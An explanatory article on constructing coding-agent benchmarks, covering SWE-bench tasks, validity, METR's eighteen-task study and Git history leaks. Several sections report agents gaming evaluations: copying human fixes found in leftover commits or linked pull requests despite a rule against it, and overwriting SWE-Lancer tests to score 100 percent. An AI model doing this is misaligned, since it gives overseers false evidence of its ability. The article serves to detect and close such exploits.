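# Constructing fair evaluations of coding agents: the development environment, the base commit and tests the agent does not see

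## How a finished code change becomes a test for an agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs software to carry out a request such as fixing a bug. To measure how often an agent succeeds, evaluators commonly take a change that human programmers have already made to a real program, restore the program to its state just before the change, and give the agent the request that led to it. The programmers usually wrote tests along with their change, which are small pieces of code that check whether the program now behaves as it should, and evaluators can use the same tests to grade the agent. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to invent a problem or a way to grade the solution. The results are difficult to interpret, however, because an agent can fail when a test is broken or pass without having done the work.

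Programmers keep a project in a *repository*, a folder that stores the code and a record of past changes. Each entry in the record is a *commit*, and anyone with a copy can restore the whole folder to its state at any commit. A user who finds a bug describes it in ordinary language in an *issue*. A programmer with a fix opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers discuss and then merge or reject. A good pull request includes *unit tests*, each of which runs one small part of the program on a chosen input and checks that the result is correct.

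The agent has two parts. The *model* is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text but cannot open files on its own. The *scaffold* is the program that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. Evaluators usually run both in a *container*, an isolated copy of a small computer system that they can delete and recreate for each run. The agent's *development environment* consists of the container's contents (the code, the software it depends on and the tools) and the limits on memory, time and network access.

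### One task from ticket to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established the format that later benchmarks of this kind extend. It contains 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects, including 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One of the Django tasks is small enough to follow from end to end.

In the issue *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the character that ends a line of text. Django compares each new username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few symbols, but in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final newline. Grosse suggested opening the pattern with `\A` and closing it with `\Z`. The maintainers kept the opening `^` and changed only the `$` to `\Z`, in both of Django's username checks. OpenAI's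 *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the merged change.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for merged pull requests that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. Of 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 qualified. For each one, they noted the *base commit*, the version of the project that both the human change and the agent start from. They then split the human change by file path. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path became the *withheld tests*, which the agent does not see. The remaining edits became the *reference patch*, which many papers call the gold patch (a patch is a file that lists the lines to add and remove).

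The builders sort the tests with a trial run that involves no agent. They install the project at the base commit, add the new tests and run them, then apply the reference patch and run them again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a *fail-to-pass* test, which shows whether the bug is gone. A test that passes both times is a *pass-to-pass* test, which catches a fix that breaks something else.

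The Linux distribution Debian archives copies of Django's test file from before and after the username fix. The older copy of *test_validators.py* checks that Django rejects usernames such as "o'connell" and "jean marc". The newer copy adds "trailingnewline", followed by a newline, to both lists of invalid usernames. The old pattern accepts that entry, so the two username tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied (fail-to-pass). Other tests in the file, such as those on minimum password length, are unrelated to the bug and should pass both times (pass-to-pass). Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate that would not install, would not run, or had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

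The agent then receives the repository at the base commit and the *task statement*, which in SWE-bench is the text of the issue. Jimenez and colleagues exclude any comment written after the pull request's first commit, since it may describe the solution. The agent also receives *instructions* on how to work, how to submit and what it must not do. Its patch is everything it has changed by the end. The *grader*, an ordinary program, resets the code to the base commit, adds the withheld tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent has resolved the task if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. An agent that follows Grosse's suggestion exactly writes a different line from the one the maintainers merged and still passes, because the tests check which usernames Django accepts, not how the pattern is written.

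In the original 2023 comparison, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks. A search program picked out some files and the model wrote a patch in one go, so it was not working as an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional programmers had screened by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset, citing flawed tests and models that had seen the answers in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the scaffold Claude Code, resolves 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks in their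 October 2026 release.

Faulty tasks matter more when scores are that high. When the best model solved one task in fifty, a few dozen impossible tasks among two thousand made little difference. The best system on V2 fails four tasks in all, so interpreting its score requires knowing whether the system or faulty tasks caused those failures.

### When a grade is right

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if "every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails", where the instruction is the task statement. A task can be invalid in two ways. The grader may reject a patch that does what the statement asks, in which case the failure is not evidence about the agent, or it may pass a patch that doesn't, which gives the agent credit it hasn't earned.

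Hardly any task meets this standard if it is taken literally, and the Django task does not. A patch could leave the old pattern alone and add a line that refuses only the username "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. Both username tests would pass, but Django would still accept every other name that ends in a newline. An agent that submitted this patch to satisfy the tests would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended task. An agent that can read the tests could write that line in a minute. The plainest reason to withhold them is that the agent would then have to guess the string.

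Weak tests also let honest mistakes through. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests for a new cache (a store for recent results) covered only the error cases. Dan and colleagues describe a cache that stores nothing and finds nothing but still passes these tests. A sincere attempt with a serious bug could pass them too.

Builders can aim for this definition, but they can check it on only a few patches. In V2, every task's reference patch passes, and the empty patch, which changes nothing, fails every task. This shows that at least one right answer passes and at least one wrong answer fails, but it doesn't show whether the tests give the right result for the other patches an agent might write.

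The definition of a valid task does not cover where a patch came from. If an agent finds the maintainers' fix on the web and pastes it in, the patch is correct and the grader is right to pass it. The task therefore counts as valid, even though the agent did not work out the fix itself. Dan and colleagues handle such cases separately, as "evaluation exploits".

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers both problems with two kinds of validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The V2 definition is close to outcome validity. The copied fix violates task validity because the agent succeeds without the ability. A container that lacks a required library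 also violates task validity, because an agent that has the ability cannot succeed. Either of the two errors can occur under either condition, which gives four cases.

| | A capable agent fails | An agent passes without doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Task validity** (ability and success) | The environment lacks something the work requires | The agent finds the finished fix and copies it |
| **Outcome validity** (success and grade) | A test demands something the task statement never mentions | The tests check so little that a wrong patch passes |

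Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for people who build or use such benchmarks. The checklist also covers how to report results. Ten of the questions concern task validity, including whether anything left over from one run can affect the next, whether the agent can access the answer, whether the environment stays frozen after release, and whether an automatic solver has shown that the tasks can be done. For code graded by unit tests, the questions about outcome validity are whether people have checked the tests and whether anyone has measured their quality, for example by how much of the code they run.

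Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. The worst case for coding was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. An agent could overwrite its password-protected test archive without the password, replace the tests with one that always passes, and score 100 percent. Passing a check in such a review is weaker evidence than failing one, though. Zhu and colleagues credited SWE-bench Verified with keeping the answer out of the agent's reach, but Dan and colleagues report that SWE-bench containers included later commits that contained the fix.

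Evaluators have three main ways to prevent the two errors: how they build the environment, whether they withhold the tests, and what they tell the agent. In the environment, installing everything the work requires keeps correct solutions from being rejected, and blocking access to the finished fix prevents unearned passes. Withholding the tests also guards against unearned passes, but it makes rejecting correct solutions more likely because the agent cannot discover a requirement that appears only in the tests. Evaluators can state that requirement in the text they give the agent, but including too much detail gives away the solution.

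The repairs in V2 suggest that rejecting correct work is a more common error in practice than making a pass too easy. Of the 480 tasks repaired or removed, 403 had a main defect that leads to correct work being rejected, 56 had one that makes a pass too easy, and 21 had one that does neither. Some of this imbalance comes from how Dan and colleagues counted the tasks and looked for defects. For 223 of the 403, the only repair specific to the task was to the grading files. One of their two audits also examined only failed runs, so it would have missed wrong patches that passed.

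### Parity with the human, and equal terms between models

People also call an evaluation unfair when the agent had less to work with than the human did, or when one model had an easier time than another. Either complaint can be justified even when the task is valid.

The Django ticket shows the first kind of unfairness at a small scale. A reviewer pointed out that the contributor's tests did not cover a newline at the start of a username. The contributor then saw that the old `^` already rejected such names, and restored it. The contributor had a review and a second attempt, and wrote the tests for their own change, while the agent submits once and is graded by tests that somebody else wrote. A capable agent can still fix the bug from the issue alone, so the grade can be right without parity. Parity matters for comparing the agent with a programmer. For that purpose, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing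 PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) put the original human patches through the same maintainer review as the agents' passing patches.

A fair comparison between models depends above all on giving them the same scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one setup for every model to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on the scaffold.

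Using the same scaffold for every model can still favor some models over others. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) ran different models with the same tools and found that some often could not call them correctly, which was enough to fail the task. They add that developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than to others. Dan and colleagues mostly ran Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds and other models in a plain one, and they report each score for a combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. They also ran three openly available models in three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst results was at most 1.7 points for two of the models and 7.5 points for the third, Inkling. The scaffold probably matters less than it did when GPT-4 was current, but evaluators cannot assume this for any given model.

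Equal terms do nothing for an invalid task. A test that rejects every correct patch treats all models alike.

### A discussion the agent cannot read

Suppose a maintainer decided how to handle an issue in a private conversation with colleagues, then wrote the reference patch and the tests. The agent gets the issue but not the conversation. The comparison between models is still on equal terms, since none of them had access to the conversation, but there is no parity between the agent and the maintainer. Validity depends on what the conversation covered. If the colleagues only told the maintainer where the bug was, the agent can find it by reading the code, and any patch that fixes it will pass. The task is harder for the agent than it was for the maintainer, but a failure still reflects the agent's ability. If the colleagues chose between two behaviours that the issue leaves open, and the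 tests accept only the one they chose, a patch can do everything the issue asks and still fail.

SWE-bench has a task much like this second case, except that the discussion took place on the pull request. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. OpenAI found that the withheld test requires a deprecation warning, a notice that the option will be removed, in the exact wording that the contributors settled on in that discussion. The issue doesn't mention a warning, so even a skilled agent could not infer the wording from it.

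Other cases are less clear. Brand and Denain describe a task whose issue is about negative hours but whose tests also check negative minutes. They counted it as erroneous under a deliberately strict standard, but a programmer could reasonably argue that anyone fixing the hours should also look at the minutes. The definition of validity cannot settle this, because people disagree about what it takes to satisfy the issue.

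Giving the agent a transcript of the private conversation would restore parity, but if the transcript contains the fix, the agent can pass without working it out. Dan and colleagues gave their engineers a narrower rule. The task statement must describe any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a withheld test checks, but it must not say how the patch achieves that behaviour. Under this rule, the scikit-learn task statement would include the wording of the warning, and the agent would have to work out where the code should raise it.

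## One evaluation from set-up to result: METR's eighteen tasks

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran a small evaluation of this kind. It tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, on eighteen tasks. METR published the full prompt and, for three of the tasks, the issue, the tests and the core of the agent's code, so readers can compare the design choices with what the agent did.

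METR's *Research Update* tried to reconcile two earlier findings. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools. (That result is now out of date, and METR (2026) could not get a reliable newer figure, mainly because more developers refused to work without AI.) METR suspected that automatic tests cover only part of what a project's maintainers require. To find out, it graded the agent's work with tests and then reviewed some of it by hand.

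### Choosing the tasks

METR took its eighteen tasks from issues in the trial. Fifteen come from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library for scientific computing with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library with about 100,000. METR kept only issues whose author had written unit tests, and selected them starting with the shortest. The human programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each of the eighteen. The average was 1.3 hours, compared with 2.0 hours across the whole trial.

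Requiring tests affects which kinds of work the evaluation includes. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt, one of two stdlib developers in the trial, describes a mix of new array and string functions, rules for checking code style, build automation and bug fixes. A new string function is easy to test because it has definite inputs and outputs, and two of the three tasks METR published are new functions of this sort. METR acknowledges that issues with many tests may also be more clearly scoped than most.

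Using the trial's issues gave METR a human time for each task, though the developers reported those times themselves. The trial randomly assigned each issue to be done with or without AI, and developers could use AI on 31 of the 56 issues from these two projects. Becker and colleagues report that the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the reference patches and withheld tests may therefore be partly Claude's work, which could make them easier for Claude to match. METR does not discuss this possibility or say whether it avoided the problem by using only issues from the group without AI.

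### A fair shot at the work

To give the agent "a fair shot", METR built and tested a development environment for each task at the base commit of the human pull request. The agent could therefore start on the issue at once instead of installing dependencies first. METR then ran the withheld tests in the same environment, so a working solution could not fail because of a difference between machines. METR does not explain how it tested the environments. The most useful check would be a trial run with the reference patch, as in SWE-bench.

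METR's staff also read all eighteen issues to check whether they depended on conversations the agent could not read. They judged that none required private knowledge and added that both projects hold their discussions in public. There is some reason to be less confident than METR was. Becker and colleagues note that about half of the trial's issues were not formally on the projects' issue lists, and they had told developers they could keep descriptions short. It is unknown how many of the eighteen came from that half.

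Burckhardt raises a different concern, that coding agents lack the conventions of a large, mature project, which "often might not be written down". This matters more for the manual review than for the tests, because an agent can write a function that returns the right values but fail review for not laying out the package the way the maintainers like. Burckhardt was still impressed by how well Claude followed stdlib's coding standards during the trial, so an agent can evidently learn many of these conventions from the existing code.

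### What the prompt asked for

METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, the ReAct agent from the evaluation framework Inspect. In a ReAct scaffold, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the output and repeats. Claude's tools let it view, search and edit files, and run Python and shell commands.

The prompt opens with the issue, followed by a slot for a link to it. METR tells the agent that it is starting in a copy of the project at the base commit, and that it should search the repository for context if anything is ambiguous. The agent must then:

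- create a branch (a separate line of changes) with random characters in its name;
- test the solution, and run any automatic style checks the project has;
- write testing instructions for a reviewer who does not know the project, try them out, and include the output in the pull request;
- open the pull request on METR's copy of the project, download the resulting patch and check that it contains the intended changes;
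- submit the pull request's web address.

Much of this concerns how the agent submits its work. Unlike an agent on SWE-bench, METR's agent had to push a branch and open a pull request, so it could solve the issue but submit the wrong branch. METR spent a few hours revising the instructions, mostly the parts about testing and version control. Telling the agent to inspect its own patch makes a botched submission less likely without revealing anything about the solution.

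METR does not say which tasks it used while revising the agent's instructions. If it used the same eighteen, the score may partly reflect wording that happens to suit them. This risk was probably small in the 2025 study, since instructions about branches and pull requests apply equally to every task. For the measurements in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff adjust the set-up on a small group of tasks and then run the agent on a separate, larger group.

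METR withheld the tests mainly to make reward hacking less likely. It adds that an agent would find it difficult or impossible to write code to fit particular tests it had never seen. A run succeeded only if it passed every test in the human pull request. METR does not mention running the project's other tests as pass-to-pass tests. These tests matter less for a task that adds a new, separate function than for a bug fix in shared code.

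### Internet access and the human's pull request

In its prompt, METR tells the agent, "You are not allowed to look at any code beyond the provided commit." A few lines later, METR says that the agent has internet access and may need context from earlier pull requests or other discussion on the site that hosts the project. The human's finished pull request was on the same site. GitHub's issue pages usually list the pull requests that refer to them, so an agent that opened the issue to read the discussion could be one click from the reference patch.

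The rule is also too narrow for its purpose because it forbids later code but not later discussion, and comments on a pull request can describe a fix in detail. METR does not report any technical barrier that enforced the rule, so compliance depended on the agent.

In several runs the agent found the human's pull request. A *leak* like this is any route by which the reference patch or the withheld tests reach the agent during a run. METR found the first cases while reviewing submissions by hand. It then checked every other run on the same issues, found a few more, and excluded all the affected runs from the analysis.

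Excluding these runs keeps copied fixes from counting as passes, but it does not show what the agent would have done without them. If the agent mostly looked for existing fixes when it was stuck, the excluded runs were likely to have failed without copying, and removing them raises the success rate. If it looked for them routinely, removing those runs should make little difference. METR reports neither how many runs it excluded nor how many it ran in total, so readers cannot bound the effect. The search may also have missed some copying because, as METR describes it, staff did not check every run on issues where the review had found none.

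### The results

The agent passed the withheld tests in 38 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then picked one run per task at random to review by hand. It left out three tasks for lack of time, so it reviewed fifteen submissions. Four of these, or 27 percent, had passed the tests, which is the figure to compare with the reviewers' verdict.

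The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem and counted a submission as mergeable only if it had none of them. Every submission had at least three of the five, so none was mergeable.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts of the work lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
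| Style, formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The top row helps show whether the tests graded the submissions correctly. In all eleven failures, the reviewer also found the core functionality missing or wrong, so there is no sign that the tests rejected correct work. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had not known the test results. METR does not say whether they knew, but its comments on one failed submission mention the tests it failed. The reviewer thought one of the four passing submissions had not properly done the core task.

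The other rows are similar for passes and failures, although with four passes only a huge difference would show. Some of these problems may be due to the prompt. METR asked the agent to test its solution and include any scripts it used, but did not ask for unit tests in the project's own format or mention documentation. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests, which alone made them unmergeable. A maintainer would be right to send such work back, but a programmer given the same prompt might have left out the same things. The style errors are easier to blame on the agent, because the prompt told it to run the project's style checks, although this assumes that the checks worked in METR's environments.

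METR estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all fifteen and 26 minutes for the four that passed, which implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers spent on an average task. These estimates suggest that a passing submission would still save a maintainer much of the work, even though none was ready to merge.

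### Slicing a string of emoji

One of the stdlib tasks was to write `sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end )`, a function that extracts part of a text by counting grapheme clusters, which are what a reader sees as single characters. JavaScript's built-in `slice` counts storage units instead, and a tulip emoji takes up two of them. If the text is a tulip emoji followed by a pizza emoji, the new function should return the pizza for the slice from position 1 to position 2, whereas the built-in function returns half the tulip.

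The issue gives the function's name and its three required arguments, and links to a related function in the library. It also states that the function should not behave like the built-in `slice`, because it must handle grapheme clusters. METR calls these instructions "specific and unambiguous". The 26 withheld tests cover cases including empty strings, positions beyond the end of the text, emoji with skin tones, and family emoji made of several joined person emoji.

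Some of the tests also use negative positions, which count from the end, so the piece of "hello" from -5 to -2 is "hel". The issue doesn't mention them. The built-in `slice` accepts negative positions, and a programmer would probably do the same, but the sentence about not matching the built-in function could lead a literal reader to reject them. Claude accepted them and passed. If it had rejected them, it would have failed the tests over a choice that the issue leaves open, and METR's description of the instructions would look too generous.

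The human's version counts the clusters with an existing library function, then goes through the text and copies the clusters in range. Claude's version records where each cluster ends and cuts the text at two of those points. METR considers the two functionally identical. The only difference in behaviour apparent from the code is that Claude's version raises an error if an argument has the wrong type, a check METR calls redundant. The reviewer also found that Claude's version was wordier than the human's and did not use the existing counting function. The submission had problems in every category except core functionality, and METR put the repair time at 15 minutes, the shortest for any passing submission.

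### A near miss and an open question

Claude failed one of the Hypothesis tasks with a patch that METR thought would take 20 minutes to repair. Hypothesis generates example values of a given type, and a user wanted it to accept a type alias, which is a new name for an existing type. Claude's patch finds the type behind the alias and generates values from that. Two of the withheld tests register a custom generator for the alias and check that Hypothesis uses it, but with Claude's patch it does not.

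The user's report doesn't mention custom generators. But METR also gave the agent a comment from the issue, with a link to the code for a similar feature and a recommendation to handle aliases "in much the same way". If that code checks for a custom generator, as the reference patch does, the agent could have discovered the requirement, so the failure reflects its work.

Another test for this task is harder to defend. It defines two aliases in terms of each other and requires Hypothesis to fail with a `RecursionError`, Python's generic error for code that calls itself too many times. The test's author commented that a nicer error would be good. An agent that detected the loop and raised a more helpful error of a different kind would have failed the test.

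In the third published task, the agent had to write a stdlib function that applies a given operation to each element of an array. Claude's version skips gaps in the array and returns the array at the end, while the human's does neither. The METR reviewer could not tell from the issue which behaviour was right, but the tests check neither point, so the ambiguity did not affect the grade. METR estimated that this submission needed 30 minutes of repairs, more than the failed patch to Hypothesis. The submission that passed the tests was therefore further from being mergeable than the one that failed.

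### How far the numbers can be trusted

METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously when it shared the study on the forum LessWrong, because the results are "pretty small". The confidence interval for the test score runs from 19 to 57 percent. METR found no mergeable submissions among fifteen, but the true rate could be as high as about 20 percent. Its original chart gave this result a confidence interval of exactly zero, an error METR corrected the next day.

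The reviewers had not written the original pull requests, and they estimated repair times by comparing each submission with the human's version. METR describes these estimates as very rough and subjective. A reviewer with access to the human solution may also mark down a reasonable alternative for being different. For its 2026 study, METR recruited maintainers, hid who had written each patch, and told them to ignore missing tests.

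Both projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they hold new code to unusually high standards of testing, documentation and style. METR expects that agents might do better on these in less strict projects. METR also made little effort to improve the model's performance. The scaffold had no specialized tools and made no significant use of parallel attempts, and METR thought that a prompt written for each project, with good examples, might close some of the gap between the test results and the review results.

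The scores are out of date. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human about one hour. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable results above 16 hours.

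## The base commit: restoring the repository to the moment before the change

An agent should start with exactly what the human programmer had before writing the change. The evaluator therefore has to choose the right commit and also remove the later ones, because restoring an old commit leaves them in the repository. SWE-bench's maintainers learned only in September 2025 that agents had been reading finished fixes in those later commits.

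### Which commit to start from

The base commit is the commit on which the programmer built the change. Most projects have a *main branch*, the line of commits that everyone shares, and a programmer begins a change by creating a separate branch from it. Once the change is ready, a *merge commit* joins the two branches. Its parents are the newest commit on the main branch and the last commit on the programmer's branch. If the work takes an hour, the main branch has probably not moved and there is only one plausible starting point, but there are several if the work takes weeks.

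Suppose a project publishes a release on 10 February and a user reports a bug on 3 March. A contributor starts a branch on 10 March, and the maintainers merge it on 31 March. In those three weeks they also merge forty other changes. An evaluator could start the agent at any of four commits:

| Candidate | Date | What the agent would have |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release | 10 February | The version the user was probably running |
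| Main branch when the issue opened | 3 March | The code as it stood when the user reported the bug |
| Point where the branch split off | 10 March | The code the contributor started from |
| Main-branch parent of the merge | 31 March | The contributor's starting code plus forty other changes |

The base commit is the one from 10 March. The February release is a poor substitute because the reference patch may edit code that did not exist yet. The commit from 3 March has the same problem to a lesser degree.

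The parent of the merge is a stronger alternative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SWE-bench, says the agent starts from the state immediately before the merge, which fits 31 March better than 10 March. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) looks for two consecutive commits that together resolve an issue and calls the older one the base. In a project that records each merged pull request as a single commit, the older one is also the state just before the merge. An agent that starts there has three weeks of work that the contributor lacked, which could make the task easier or harder.

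Either choice can produce a correct grade if the reference patch and the withheld tests come from a comparison with the same commit. If an evaluator mixes the two, so that the agent starts from 10 March but the test files come from 31 March, some tests may call functions that other people added in between, and every correct patch will then fail. A trial run with the reference patch should expose this, since it will fail too.

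Contributors on long-running branches often merge newer work from the main branch into their own. If the contributor does this on 24 March, comparing the branch with the 10 March commit would put two weeks of other people's changes into the reference patch. The evaluator should then use the newest commit that the two branches share, which is the state of the main branch on 24 March.

Some evaluations don't need a separate base commit for each task. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) freezes two repositories at a fixed date and uses each snapshot for 50 pull requests merged later. This works because the grade depends only on how well the agent predicts which files each pull request changed. It would work badly for patches that have to pass tests, because later pull requests build on earlier ones.

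### Hard cases

Maintainers sometimes fix a bug in two pull requests, for example one that reorganises the code and another that corrects the error. The base commit of the correction already contains the reorganisation, so an agent that starts there has less to do than the issue suggests. The grade can still be right, because the withheld tests check the remaining work, but a comparison with the human's total working time would make the agent look better than it is. The trial run catches the problem only if the base already contains the entire fix, so that no test fails before the reference patch is applied. An evaluator who wants to test the whole job can set the base to the commit before the first pull request and combine the two changes into one reference patch.

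A pull request that closes three issues has one base commit, and all three bugs are present in it. The agent needs all three issue texts, or the tests will check for fixes it was never asked to make. An evaluator who wants three separate tasks must also split the reference patch and the tests.

The issue text needs its own cut-off, because discussion often continues after the fix and a maintainer who closes an issue may explain how they solved it. In the example above, a cut-off at the merge would include three weeks of remarks on the contributor's drafts. SWE-bench's cut-off at the first commit is safer, but it does not help if somebody later edits the original report. It also does not remove a fix that the user proposed from the start, as Grosse did for Django, though the human programmer had that hint too.

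### Why later commits stay in the repository

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), Git, the program most projects use to record changes, stores each commit as an object that points to its parent commits and a snapshot of the whole folder. Git identifies every object by a *hash*, a code computed from the object's contents, so any change to a commit gives it a new hash.

Each commit links only to earlier commits. Starting from the 10 March commit, Git can trace every ancestor but cannot reach the merge of 31 March. To find newer commits, it relies on *references*, which are named pointers such as branches and tags. Tags usually mark releases. A downloaded copy also records where each branch stood on the server, and Git keeps a log of where its references pointed in the past.

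Evaluators usually download the current version of a project and then restore the base commit. Restoring it changes the visible files and moves a pointer, but all the later commits are still stored, and other branches and tags still lead to them. For this reason, LogicStar, a company that repackaged SWE-bench's container images to save space, rejected the shortcut of downloading each project's latest state.

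Deleting the other references is not enough either. The later commits become *unreachable*, meaning that no reference leads to them, but Git keeps them until a clean-up removes them. By default, the clean-up keeps recent objects and any still listed in Git's log of where references used to point. This protects programmers who delete a branch by mistake, but it also lets an agent recover a deleted fix by inspecting Git's storage directly.

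### How the leak came to light

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn posted *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation* on SWE-bench's issue tracker. Agents had been reading later commits that contained the reference patch. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they already had code to remove later history and had wrongly believed it was enough. They said only recent models exploited the gap, and only in a small fraction of runs. That estimate was weakly supported, because it came from a quick preliminary search and nobody had an automatic way to check old runs.

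The team then released images without the later commits. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, mentions a further clean-up in early 2026. The same leak was reported in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, also found it in Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-PolyBench and SWE-bench Multilingual.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code that built SWE-bench Multilingual's images properly cleaned only the Python repositories. For the other languages, it removed the link to the project's server but left the local history intact. An agent could use a pull request number from the task statement to find the fix in that history.

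Repairs also reached users unevenly. SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but its code for building new ones still left the history in. CAIS repaired its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro and warned that the official images in Harbor, a framework for running evaluations, might still have the leak. Jain was using SWE-bench images that predated the fix. Evaluators therefore have to inspect the images they run, even if the benchmark's maintainers have announced a fix.

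### What the leak did to scores

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro with and without the later history. The files were identical in both conditions, the agents had no internet access, and each model attempted every task five times. These are six of the models:

| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Change in points |
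|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Most of the other models changed by about a point or less. The leak raised some models' scores more than others, so it also distorted the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 appears about three points better than Opus 4.5 when the later history is present, but scores about three points lower when that history is removed.

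The comparison also measures copying directly by counting solved tasks in which the agent opened the exact commit containing the fix. These made up 4.7 percent of all tasks for Opus 4.6 and 5.3 percent for GPT-5.4. Both figures are lower limits on how often agents saw the fix, because the same edit may also appear in a release commit or on another branch. But GPT-5.4 opened the fix in more tasks than it lost when the history was removed, so it could presumably have solved some of them without seeing the fix.

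Telling an agent to consult the repository's history can make the leak much worse, even though it sounds like good practice. In a further test, four Qwen models were told to read each file's history before editing it and to search the whole repository's history for names mentioned in the task. Qwen3.6 27B then scored 66.8 percent, compared with 51.4 percent under the normal instructions and 49.7 percent with the later history removed.

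*Claw-SWE-Bench* reports a similar comparison for eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. None scored higher after the clean-up. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model had only one run per condition, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

### Pruning the history or starting a new one

An evaluator can close the leak by *pruning*, which deletes everything except the base commit and its ancestors. The evaluator can also create a new repository whose only commit contains the files as they were at the base commit.

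Rajendhran's company, Superconductor, builds benchmarks from a team's own pull requests. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports that an audit of 339 runs found 49 in which the agent retrieved the human solution. The agent reused the code directly in 32 of these and relied on the solution without copying it in the other 17. The company now removes the repository's link to the server and every reference except the working branch, empties the log of past positions, and then deletes the unreachable objects. The log must be emptied first because Git will not delete objects that the log still references.

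Evaluators should prune commits by ancestry rather than by date. In the earlier example, the contributor's drafts date from mid-March, so deleting only commits dated after the 31 March base would leave those drafts, and much of the fix, in the repository.

CAIS uses the single-commit approach for SWE-Bench Pro and restores the original history only for grading. This approach is simpler to get right, but CAIS keeps the history in a hidden folder in the container, where an agent that searches the whole disk might find it. Storing the history elsewhere until the agent has finished would be safer.

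The single commit is the less realistic of the two remedies. Programmers read old commits to learn why a line exists or how someone fixed a similar bug. When a recent change has broken something that used to work (a *regression*), finding that change may be most of the job. *SWE-Time* (2026) has tasks of this kind, in which the agent receives a report of a regression and the history up to a cut-off, with the original commit identities. A single-commit repository would make these tasks impossible. The new commit also has a new hash, so the agent can't look up old commits mentioned in the issue or the code. Some projects work out their version number from tags during installation, so either remedy can break the set-up if it removes the tags.

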